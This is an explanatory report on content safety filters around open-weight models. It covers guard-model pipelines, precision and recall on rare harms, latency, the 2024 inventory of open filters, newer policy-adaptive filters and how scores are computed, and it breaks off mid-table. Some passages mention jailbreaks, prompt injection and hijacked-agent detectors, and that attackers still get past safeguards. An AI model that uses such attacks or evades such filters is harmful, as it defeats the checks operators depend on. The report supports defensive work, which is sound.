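# Content safety filters for open-weight AI models: what exists, what is missing and what research is needed

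## What content safety filters do around open-weight models

A content safety filter is a program, separate from an AI model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and flags content that breaks a safety policy. The policy sets out what the application should not handle, such as instructions for making weapons, harassment or encouragement of self-harm. Many current filters, called guard models, are themselves language models trained to classify text. Others are far simpler, and some are just lists of forbidden words.

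An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A company that serves a closed model, available only through its own website or programming interface, usually chooses the filters for its customers. With an open-weight model, the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model in a product, chooses which filters to use, if any. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of a 2024 expert meeting, reports that developers often struggle to find a filter that suits their use and runs fast enough, and that they have to run time-consuming tests themselves.

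### From request to answer

Suppose a small company has built a household-advice chatbot on a downloaded model, and a user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed. The message first reaches an input filter. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), such a filter screens out requests that the application is not meant to serve and looks for attempts to trick the main model into breaking its rules. This question is neither, so it passes to the main model, which writes an answer.

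An output filter then checks that answer, because an innocent question can still draw a harmful reply. The user needs a warning about toxic fumes, but the model could give detailed directions for producing them. Those directions would break the policy, and the input filter could not have detected them from the question.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates the output check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the documentation for Amazon's hosted service, describes a default mode that holds back each piece of the answer until the filter has scanned it. This makes the filtering more accurate, but users wait a little longer. Amazon also offers an asynchronous mode that avoids this delay.

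The filter produces only a label or a score, and the operator decides what to do with it. The crudest response is to block the message and show a standard refusal. François and colleagues warn that users can find such refusals unhelpful and that in some high-risk situations the refusal itself does harm. For example, someone who writes about suicide may need a helpline number more than an apology. The operator can instead replace the answer with prepared text, or let the message through and record the flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a guard model that applies a policy the operator supplies, also suggests sending flagged items to a review queue, ranking them lower, or passing ambiguous cases to a person.

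### Filters that come attached

The provider of a closed model already runs most of this filtering for its customers. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes a service that passes both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can choose whether the service blocks content of low, medium or high severity. For OpenAI's models on the platform, only customers with Microsoft's approval can switch the filters off altogether. Microsoft also turns filters on by default for models it serves through its "serverless" interface. An operator who rents a model from a host may therefore get filters with it, but they don't come with downloaded weights.

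OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to reproduce the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

Attached filters also have drawbacks, and customers have little say in them. When Anthropic launched its closed model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests on certain topics, including some about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had tuned the filters cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under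 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows a fallback rate of 100% when independent testers ran one programming benchmark, so they were not measuring the model they had meant to test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. An operator running its own filter could have made a similar change without waiting for a supplier, but would first have had to notice the problem.

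### Filters, refusal training and the wider system

Filters differ from refusal training, in which a developer adjusts the main model's weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Refusal training is built into the weights an operator downloads. It gives the operator no separate score to log or setting to adjust, and changing what the model refuses generally means training it again. A filter is separate from the main model, so an operator can replace it or use the same one with several models, and it can catch harmful answers that the main model's training failed to prevent.

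Large developers train their models to respond safely and also add classifiers around them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's own use of this combination as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of such layered systems but adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Filters have a more basic limit with open-weight models, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

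The layered approach rests on a broader claim that safety depends on the whole system as much as on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made an influential case for this claim in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write every such email would also have to refuse ordinary office correspondence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

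They allow exceptions. For example, child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so training a model to refuse to produce it makes sense. The position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) is closer to theirs than its title suggests. The paper argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

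The phishing argument also partly counts against filters. A filter applied to one message at a time is no better placed than the model to judge an innocent email, because both have the same text. The operator can do better by using information that the main model lacks, such as the purpose of the product or the history of an account. Narayanan and Kapoor note that judging an account after hundreds of requests is easier than judging each request as it arrives. This is a reason to filter stored conversations as well as live ones.

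### Live traffic and stored data

Online filtering checks live traffic while a user waits for the answer, and offline filtering checks stored material. François and colleagues list several offline uses: removing personal information or abuse material from training data, searching logs for hostile prompts to use in a test set, and looking for problems in a model's past answers. The main technical difference is the time available, since a chatbot can't hold every reply for several seconds but an offline job can run overnight.

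An operator might therefore use a small filter live and a larger one offline. François and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama Guard model with 1 billion parameters in production and Google's ShieldGemma model with 27 billion offline. Using a different filter offline also helps because the small one, if run again over the logs, would miss the same harmful content it missed in live traffic.

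The two can also work in sequence. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers set to catch nearly everything relevant. A slower model then reasons about the content they flag, sometimes after the user has already received the answer. The first stage has to err on the side of flagging, because the second can dismiss false alarms but doesn't check anything the first let through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage version that needs less computing power. Every prompt is checked against simple text patterns, about 80% continue to a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and only about 2% reach a small language model on a graphics processor. Those shares hold for traffic that resembles the training data, and more prompts could reach the language model if the traffic is unfamiliar.

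### Counting the errors

A filter makes two kinds of error. A false positive is safe content that it flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Four measures describe how often this happens:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
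- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The filter catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful messages. It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 safe ones. Suppose the same filter then screens a test set of the same size in which half the messages are harmful.

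| | Live traffic, 0.5% harmful | Test set, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 4,500 | 450,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 50,000 |
| Safe messages wrongly flagged | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 18% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The filter is the same in both columns. Harmful messages are rare in live traffic, so even a small false positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. An operator who relies on an F1 of 0.94 in a filter's documentation and blocks every flagged message will block more than four safe messages for each harmful one.

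The effect appears well beyond chatbots. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. The paper advises evaluators to state their assumed share of attacks and to report precision over a range of plausible shares. Precision also depends on which harmless cases the test contains. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector was good at ranking attacks above harmless cases, but when attacks made up 2% of the total, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

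Operators can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item, but the filter then misses more harmful content. How much more depends on the filter, and F1 at the default threshold predicts it poorly. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares Iris, a guard model for reviewing logs, with several other models. On users' requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. When each model's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek caught fewer because the scores of reasoning models like it cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate clear violations from doubtful cases.

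Even the better result could mean mostly false alarms. If Iris kept those rates on the million messages above, it would catch 3,930 harmful ones and wrongly flag 49,750. Ovalle and colleagues caution that error rates on real traffic may differ from those on their test, and recommend choosing a threshold using a labelled sample of the operator's own conversations.

A second check helps because a much larger share of the messages it sees are harmful. In the worked example, 18% of the 24,400 flagged messages are harmful, against 0.5% of the original traffic. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 4,050 harmful messages and only 398 safe ones, for a precision of 91%. Recall would fall to 81%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since filters with similar training data are likely to misclassify the same messages.

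### What filtering costs

Delay is the drawback of filters that users notice first. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average of roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds per check for guard models such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and a chatbot that filters both input and output may incur that delay twice. Careful engineering reduces it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that aims to complete at least nine calls in ten in under 100 milliseconds and has a measured median of about 19 to 25 milliseconds. Its filter outputs a single word, allow or block, and about 93% of its input is a fixed preamble that the server can process once and reuse.

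Filters vary even more in the memory and computing power they need. The classifier in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* takes about 80 megabytes and runs on an ordinary processor, whereas Iris Content Guard runs on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. *PGuard* (2026) reports that serving a large guard model alongside the main one can raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the main model alone. PGuard itself is built into the main model and adds 3.6% to the cost for text. Open weights make this kind of filter possible because it needs access to the model's internals, but the filter is also tied to that model. OpenAI, a well-funded developer, has considered it worthwhile to spend as much as 16% of total computing power on reasoning about safety in some recent launches.

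Filters can wrongly block users who have made harmless requests. *Exstill* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of them. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged more than twice that share, although the two models' F1 scores for detecting harm were within about one point of each other. These errors can also affect some groups more than others. François and colleagues recall that early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared alongside abuse in its training data.

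Filters also need maintenance. François and colleagues note that both the main model and its filters may need retraining as users change what they ask about and how they phrase it. A conventional classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, so a new policy can also require retraining. The provider of a closed service does this work for all its customers, while operators who run their own models have to find time to do it themselves, in addition to maintaining their product.

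## The 2024 inventory of open filters and the gaps it found

In late 2024, a group of researchers, engineers and policy specialists compiled a table of 20 open filters and related tools, along with a list of gaps. François and colleagues published both in June 2025 in the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The inventory is a useful baseline because it describes the field just before developers released many more filters for other languages, for images and for operators' own policies.

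### Who made it

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 people took part. According to Mozilla, twelve of them spent six weeks beforehand writing a 40-page background paper. The meeting was an official preparatory event for the February 2025 AI Action Summit in France. François and colleagues updated their paper in April 2025.

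*IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) announced five tracks of work, which became the paper's research priorities. They are content safety filters, safety tools for open models, the risks of AI agents, ways for affected communities to influence safety decisions, and gaps in existing lists of harms.

Employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) co-wrote the paper, and filters from Meta, Google and Ai2 take up ten of the 20 rows. These employees knew the filters well, but they were describing their employers' products. Nouha Dziri co-wrote both this paper and the one on Ai2's filter, WildGuard.

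### The reporting template

Developers had asked for a standard format for comparing filters, so François and colleagues describe each one in 16 fields. WildGuard's entries show how the template works.

| Field | What it records | Entry for WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Filter type | Guard model, toolkit or conventional classifier | Guard model |
| Use case | The risk the filter reduces | Hate, abuse and profanity; child sexual abuse material |
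| Input media | Text, images or other media | Text |
| Languages | Human or programming languages | English only |
| Guarding objective | Inputs, outputs or whole conversations | Inputs and outputs |
| Policy coverage | Harm categories built into the filter | Malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation, privacy |
| Openness | What the developer released | Weights, training data, documentation |
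| Licence | Terms of use | Apache 2.0 |
| Distribution | Download or hosted service | Weights only |
| Performance | Where to find test results | "See model card" |
| Size | Number of parameters | 7 billion |
| Output format | Score, label or text | Text |
| Context window | How much text the filter can read at once | 32,000 tokens (word fragments) |
| Source | Link to the filter's page | Link |
| Explanation | Whether the filter gives reasons | No |
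| Customisation | How far an operator can adapt it | Yes |

An operator can use some of these fields to rule out a filter before testing it. Context windows range from 512 tokens for PromptGuard, Meta's detector of attempts to manipulate a model, to 128,000 for most versions of Llama Guard 3. An operator would have to split long documents to check them with PromptGuard. Licence and openness need separate fields because developers can publish a tool's weights but forbid its commercial use, as they do for three tools in the inventory.

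The output format matters because an operator can set a threshold only if the filter provides a score. None of the 20 entries lists a score; 18 list text and two list a label. This understates what some filters can do. The inventory lists ShieldGemma's output as text, but *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a report on the French company Mistral's guard model, lists it as a score.

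### What the 20 rows contain

Thirteen of the 20 tools work only in English. Six cover between four and eight human languages, and the last, a code scanner, covers seven programming languages. Only one tool, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, accepts images, and none accepts sound or video. According to the inventory, four developers released their training data and two tools explain their verdicts. It lists 13 tools as customisable and all 20 as suitable for both inputs and outputs.

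These totals combine different kinds of tools. They include three toolkits for building safeguards (Guardrails AI, NeMo Guardrails and Guidance AI), two models that look for factual errors, a sentiment analysis package, the code scanner and PromptGuard. The other 12 are general-purpose guard models. Eight of them work only in English, and the other four are all versions of Llama Guard, so an operator who needed another language had only that product family to choose from. The two tools credited with explanations are both toolkits, so none of the guard models gave reasons.

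The inventory's labels are also confusing. The main table uses "safeguard LLM" to mean a guard model, but an appendix uses the same heading for toolkits and describes guard models under "programmable LLM guardrails". The distribution field lists the three toolkits as "weights only", although they are software packages.

The count for training data is probably too low. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its Aegis guard on the Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset. François and colleagues list that dataset elsewhere in their paper, but not under Aegis in the inventory.

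### Gaps by type of harm

François and colleagues also looked for tools to counter five types of harm at each stage of work after a model's initial training. These stages were data, fine-tuning, filtering, evaluation and monitoring.

Child safety has some of the most serious gaps. Existing filters compare a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each image with the hashes of known abuse images, so they miss new images, including those made with AI. Operators need permission to use some of these tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and the tools were designed for social media. Better filters would need training data, but the law restricts who may possess abuse material and offers researchers no clear protection, so sharing datasets is difficult. The few datasets in the paper are in English, and there was no open benchmark for testing a model on child safety.

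There are many datasets and benchmarks for general harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of violence, but they are hard to combine because they use different harm categories. Anyone who merges two datasets may have to relabel the examples. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of single messages. The filters mainly check English text in chatbots, and each covers only some of the harms.

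For privacy tools, some datasets of personal information were licensed for academic use only, and no leaderboard compared tools that detect such information. François and colleagues also found too little non-English data on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the training methods that might protect a model were still research prototypes.

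The paper lists no gaps for bias and discrimination. It probably should, because it names no filters, tuning tools or monitoring tools for this type of harm.

### Barriers and proposed directions

Some obstacles affect every type of harm. A major one is the lack of practical guidance on choosing and installing a filter. Filters are also often used on material unlike their training data, such as conversations when the training data was ordinary text. Some filters accept a new list of harms, but adapting them takes extra work and testing. No open, standard test covers different languages and types of content, so weaknesses can go unnoticed. François and colleagues cite the finding that Google's Perspective API flags more content in German than in other languages.

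The paper proposes five directions for future work:

- A practical guide, or "cookbook", would help developers choose policies and tools for their product, language and jurisdiction.
- Filters should handle more media, since most were limited to text or to text and images.
- Guard models should cover more languages. Perspective API was available in 18, but most guard models worked in English or a handful of languages.
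- Operators should have more control over thresholds, policies and exceptions. One promising method from Google adapts a language model to a new policy with a few hundred examples.
- Filters should be more transparent about why they flag an item, perhaps by giving an explanation with each verdict.

François and colleagues leave better testing off their list of five, although they name inadequate testing as a barrier and mention testing when they introduce the list. The omission is odd because, without a test, an operator can't tell whether a filter works in a new language or with a custom policy.

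The paper's other research priorities also affect filters. A filter depends on a list of harms, and François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists probably over-represent the views of AI developers. For agents, they call for safeguards that judge a series of actions together.

### Limits of the inventory

François and colleagues focused on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little technical skill. They considered simple jailbreaks but left out skilled attackers, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, so a filter's inclusion in the inventory doesn't show that it can withstand a skilled attacker. The paper also did not cover AI's wider effects on work, education and the environment.

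The inventory omits some relevant tools, including Perspective API and a voice-safety model from the games company Roblox, both of which appear elsewhere in the paper. It also omits IBM's Granite Guardian, published in 2024. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes that model as able to check for harmful content and for answers that depart from their source documents.

The customisation field is the least reliable. It is defined as how much control an operator has, but every entry is a yes or no. All ten filters from the contributors' own organisations get a yes, as do the three toolkits, while the other seven tools get a no. Aegis, which NVIDIA made by fine-tuning the original Llama Guard, gets a no, although the later Llama Guard models in the table all get a yes. The contributors may have known their own filters better. Calvi and colleagues apply a stricter test, which is whether the developer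 designed the filter to accept a changed policy when it runs. ShieldGemma passes that test, but WildGuard doesn't.

An experiment with a newer Llama Guard supports the stricter test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that when Llama Guard 4 was given the full content policy of the social network Bluesky, it did worse on all four parts of the evaluation than Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model Meta based it on. Llama Guard 4 could take the policy as text, but its training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made it worse at applying a different policy.

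For performance, the inventory only refers readers to each developer's own results, which hides large differences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on the same 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Four of the models in the 2024 inventory had these F1 scores:

| Filter | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% |
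| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48.4% |

Part of the spread may come from differences in policy. ShieldGemma has four harm categories, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), while the test covers nine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ShieldGemma's main fault was flagging too many safe prompts.

The same test casts doubt on the inventory's language field. WildGuard, listed as English-only, scored 86.3% on English prompts and 86.7% on Chinese ones. The two sets contain different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but an operator who excluded WildGuard because of that listing might have missed a usable filter for Chinese.

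### Open filters released since

The next table lists eight of the main open filters released since the convening. Calvi and colleagues compare most of them by size, media and adaptability. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) are the developers' own accounts of their filters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the release months of Qwen3Guard's streaming version and gpt-oss-safeguard. Sizes are in billions of parameters. "Tested in 28" means that Calvi and colleagues ran the filter on a benchmark with 28 languages, which doesn't guarantee good results in each.

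| Filter | Date | Size | Media | Languages | Licence | Policy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | March 2025 | 4 | Images | Not applicable | Gemma terms | Yes |
| PolyGuard | April 2025 | 0.5–8 | Text | 17 | Open weights | No |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 12 | Text, images | Several | Llama licence | No |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 0.6–8 | Text | 119 | Apache 2.0 | No |
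| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 20, 120 | Text | Tested in 28 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | By July 2026 | 4 | Text, one image | 12 | Gemma terms for the base model | Yes |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | July 2026 | 3 | Text, images | Tested in 28 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (Astroware AI) | November 2026 | 0.8 | Text | English; 17 in a second version | Open weights | No |

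Operator control has advanced furthest of the five directions. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open safety models released to developers in 2026 are policy-adaptive, which means they apply whatever written policy the operator supplies. Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, an open safety-tools initiative, after the convening, and François now runs it. Developers have begun to test whether models can adapt this way. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, describes a test that changes the correct verdict on the same content by adding or deleting rules.

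Filters also cover more types of media than before. Ponak slightly overstates the change by describing the 2024 generation as consistently text-only and the newest filters as able to read images by default. The 2024 inventory contains one filter for images, and the newer HaloGuard 2.0 reads only text. Filters for sound and video remain less common, though *GuardReasoner-Omni* presents one that handles both. Some developers release only part of their work. The weights of CoPE-B's text version are public, but only subscribers can use the version that handles other media.

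PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard each cover many languages with one family of models, while *Bielik Guard* introduces filters built specifically for Polish.

Progress on transparency is less clear. Several newer filters explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not identify the harmful passage. Wu and colleagues asked guard models to quote the text that justified each verdict, then compared the quotes with passages chosen mostly by other AI models. The best performer, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 12% to 15% for overlap, although its verdicts had F1 scores of 84% to 88%. An operator who reads its explanations to investigate a false positive could easily be misled.

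Singh's team released the weights and training data for Nemotron 3.5, except for some material that licences or privacy rules prevented them from sharing. Such datasets are still hard to combine because, according to Singh and colleagues, the field has no common standard for harm categories.

### How later surveys differ

Other surveys sort filters in ways that avoid some of the inventory's problems. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) divides them by technology into hosted services, classifiers built on BERT (an older and smaller kind of language model) and large language models. Such a division would help separate PromptGuard, which has 86 million parameters, from the much larger models that share its label in the 2024 inventory. *SoK* (2025) uses six dimensions, including whether a safeguard judges single tokens, whole messages or entire sessions. The inventory can't show such differences,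 because all 20 tools have the same entry for what they guard.

Lenin and colleagues also ask whether a filter can judge an answer while the main model is still writing it. Among the earlier output filters they compare, Qwen3Guard-Stream is the only open one that can.

The *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape* is an online catalogue of open and commercial tools. It is much broader than the 2024 inventory and includes image-matching software and review systems for human moderators. It is less useful for choosing a guard model because it has no standard fields for languages or licences, and several entries lack a description.

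Developers also publish their own comparisons, which need more caution. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares the platform of that name with four competitors on five features, and only OpenGuardrails has all five. The comparison also reduces openness to a single column and classes PromptGuard 2 as not open source. The 2024 inventory gives operators more information about the first PromptGuard, recording that Meta released the weights under its own licence.

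*Safety-Flag* (2026) comes closer to the performance comparison that the inventory lacks. It ranks content moderation models on a leaderboard using seven public benchmarks, and publishes each model's verdict and confidence for every item. It reports results for each benchmark separately because each reflects its creators' policy on what counts as harmful.

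## How a filter turns text into a verdict

Like any language model, a guard model splits its input into tokens and turns them, in one pass through the network, into long lists of numbers called hidden states. From the last hidden state it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Guard models differ in how they turn these numbers into a verdict. Some write the verdict in words, some compare the logits for "yes" and "no", some feed the hidden states to a small classifier, and some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The method determines whether the operator gets a score, whether the filter can stop an answer halfway through, and how long each check takes.

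### Writing a label

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated filtering as following written instructions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on about 10,500 labelled prompts and answers. The filter's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format.

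The model then writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The same model outputs "safe" when instructed to judge the user, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when instructed to judge the assistant.

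Meta's team also trained the model to rely on the list of categories in the prompt rather than a fixed set. In some training examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. An operator can therefore drop a category by removing it from the prompt, although adapting such a filter to a very different policy is harder.

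A short label is quick to produce because a language model reads its whole input and writes the first token in one pass, then needs another pass for each further token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *REALGUARD* that a check takes 29 milliseconds with Llama Guard 3, which writes about three tokens, and 244 milliseconds with Roblox Guard 1.0, which writes about 54. Model size also affects speed. Llama Guard 4 has 50% more parameters than Llama Guard 3 and takes 62 milliseconds to write about the same number of tokens.

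When the verdict is a single token, the filter spends nearly all its time reading the input. The production system in *Persona Guardrail* therefore rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit before they reach the graphics processor. This saves time, but the system never checks whether those prompts are harmful.

A plain label leaves the operator with no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the label-writing version of Alibaba's filter, partly solves this with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers found controversial examples by training pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe text and collecting the cases on which each pair disagreed. Inan and colleagues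 note that software can get finer control by using the probability that a filter gives to its first token, "safe" or "unsafe", as a score.

### Turning "yes" and "no" into a score

Google's filter in *ShieldGemma* (2024) makes this kind of probability its main output. Its prompt contains the text to check and one policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates the policy. Software then compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Mistral's filter in *Shieldstral* works in a similar way, with a question that the operator writes. Its formula is

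s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the logits for the two words. Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so s = 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69. At Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the text. An operator who sets the threshold to 0.75 lets the same text through. Only the gap between the logits matters. Here it is 0.8, and to reach a score of 0.75 it would have to be at least ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10.

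ShieldGemma's formula has two extra settings, a temperature T and a constant α:

s = (exp(LL_yes / T) + α) / (exp(LL_yes / T) + exp(LL_no / T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests, this formula gives the same result as the simpler one. A higher temperature T moves scores towards 0.5, so with T = 2 the score in the example falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A higher α has the most effect when both words have a low probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 2% and "No" has 1%, the score is 0.67 with α = 0 but only 0.52 with α = 0.1.

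An operator would have to compare these scores with labelled examples to find out what share of texts scoring 0.69 break the policy. The share isn't necessarily 69%, although the scores look like probabilities.

ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time and takes the highest score as the overall score. The operator can set a different threshold for each policy, but four policies require four checks, whereas Llama Guard covers its whole list in one. Each extra check can also add false positives. If each of four checks wrongly flagged 2% of safe messages and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag 7.8% of them.

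### Scoring every token

Filters that write a label or answer a yes/no question normally wait for the model's complete response. An operator could run one repeatedly on a partial response, but the computation grows quickly because the filter rereads the earlier text each time. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this by sending everything written so far to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token response, the filter reads 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, while a streaming filter reads each token once, for a total of 320. For a response twice as long, the totals are 6,720 and 640.

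Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 do this with a linear head, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard 2.0 from a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. They removed the part that predicts the next word and attached a head that calculates

p_t = softmax(W h_t + b)_unsafe

Here h_t is the hidden state at token t, a list of 1,024 numbers. W holds two weights for each number, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and b holds one constant for each label. Softmax turns the two totals into probabilities, as in the yes/no formula. The hidden state depends only on the request and the answer up to that token, so one pass scores the answer at every token. The developers' previous filter, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), checks requests and writes a label. A streaming filter that used this method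 would have to write a new label after every token.

Qwen3Guard-Stream has separate heads for the request and the answer, and each predicts a severity level and a harm category. HaloGuard 2.0 scores only the answer and uses the request as context.

Streaming filters have to decide with less information because, as *FreoStream* (2026) points out, they can't see the tokens that the main model hasn't written yet. An answer that starts by listing what a chemical synthesis requires could become a textbook overview, a refusal or a usable recipe.

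#### Finding where the harm starts

To train a streaming filter, developers need to know where each harmful answer becomes harmful. Lenin and colleagues call this point the onset and define it as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer restates the question, gives a warning and then sets out a dangerous procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure. Tokens before the onset get the label "safe" and the rest get "unsafe". The same rule applies if the answer opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions.

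Most safety datasets label only whole answers, so the Qwen team had to work out the token labels. Their method has three steps:

1. They cut an unsafe answer off after each token and have several language models write continuations. Qwen3Guard-Gen checks the completed answers. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the cut-off text becomes a candidate. With ten continuations, nine harmful ones would be enough and eight would not.
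2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the cut-off text without guessing what comes next. This step is necessary because language models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.
3. The first token that passes both tests becomes the boundary. That token and everything after it get the original label of the whole answer.

HaloGuard 2.0's developers used two methods to mark where an answer becomes unsafe. For their main dataset, an AI judge quoted the first unsafe passage and software located the quotation in the answer. They left answers out of the training calculation if two judges disagreed. For a later dataset, they generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began. To teach the filter when to flag an answer, as well as what to flag, they gave extra weight in training to tokens within 16 positions of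 the point where an answer changes from safe to unsafe.

The Qwen team tested the timing of Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. They used sentences because people often disagree about the exact token where harm begins. The filter's first flag fell in the marked sentence in about 86% of cases. The team also reports that streaming lowers F1 by only about two points on average compared with judging the full text. The loss is larger in some cases. On a test of multilingual prompts, the smallest Stream model scored 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the Gen model of the same size.

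#### Deciding when to stop

A filter that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. In tests such as those in *NExT-Guard* (2026), an answer counts as flagged if the filter triggers on any token. If each token of a safe answer had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, a 300-token answer would have a 26% chance of a false alarm.

Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore flags an answer only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer if two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 or a single token scores at least 0.975. The second condition catches harmful answers only one token long. The following sequence shows how the rule works.

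| Token | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.12 | Continue |
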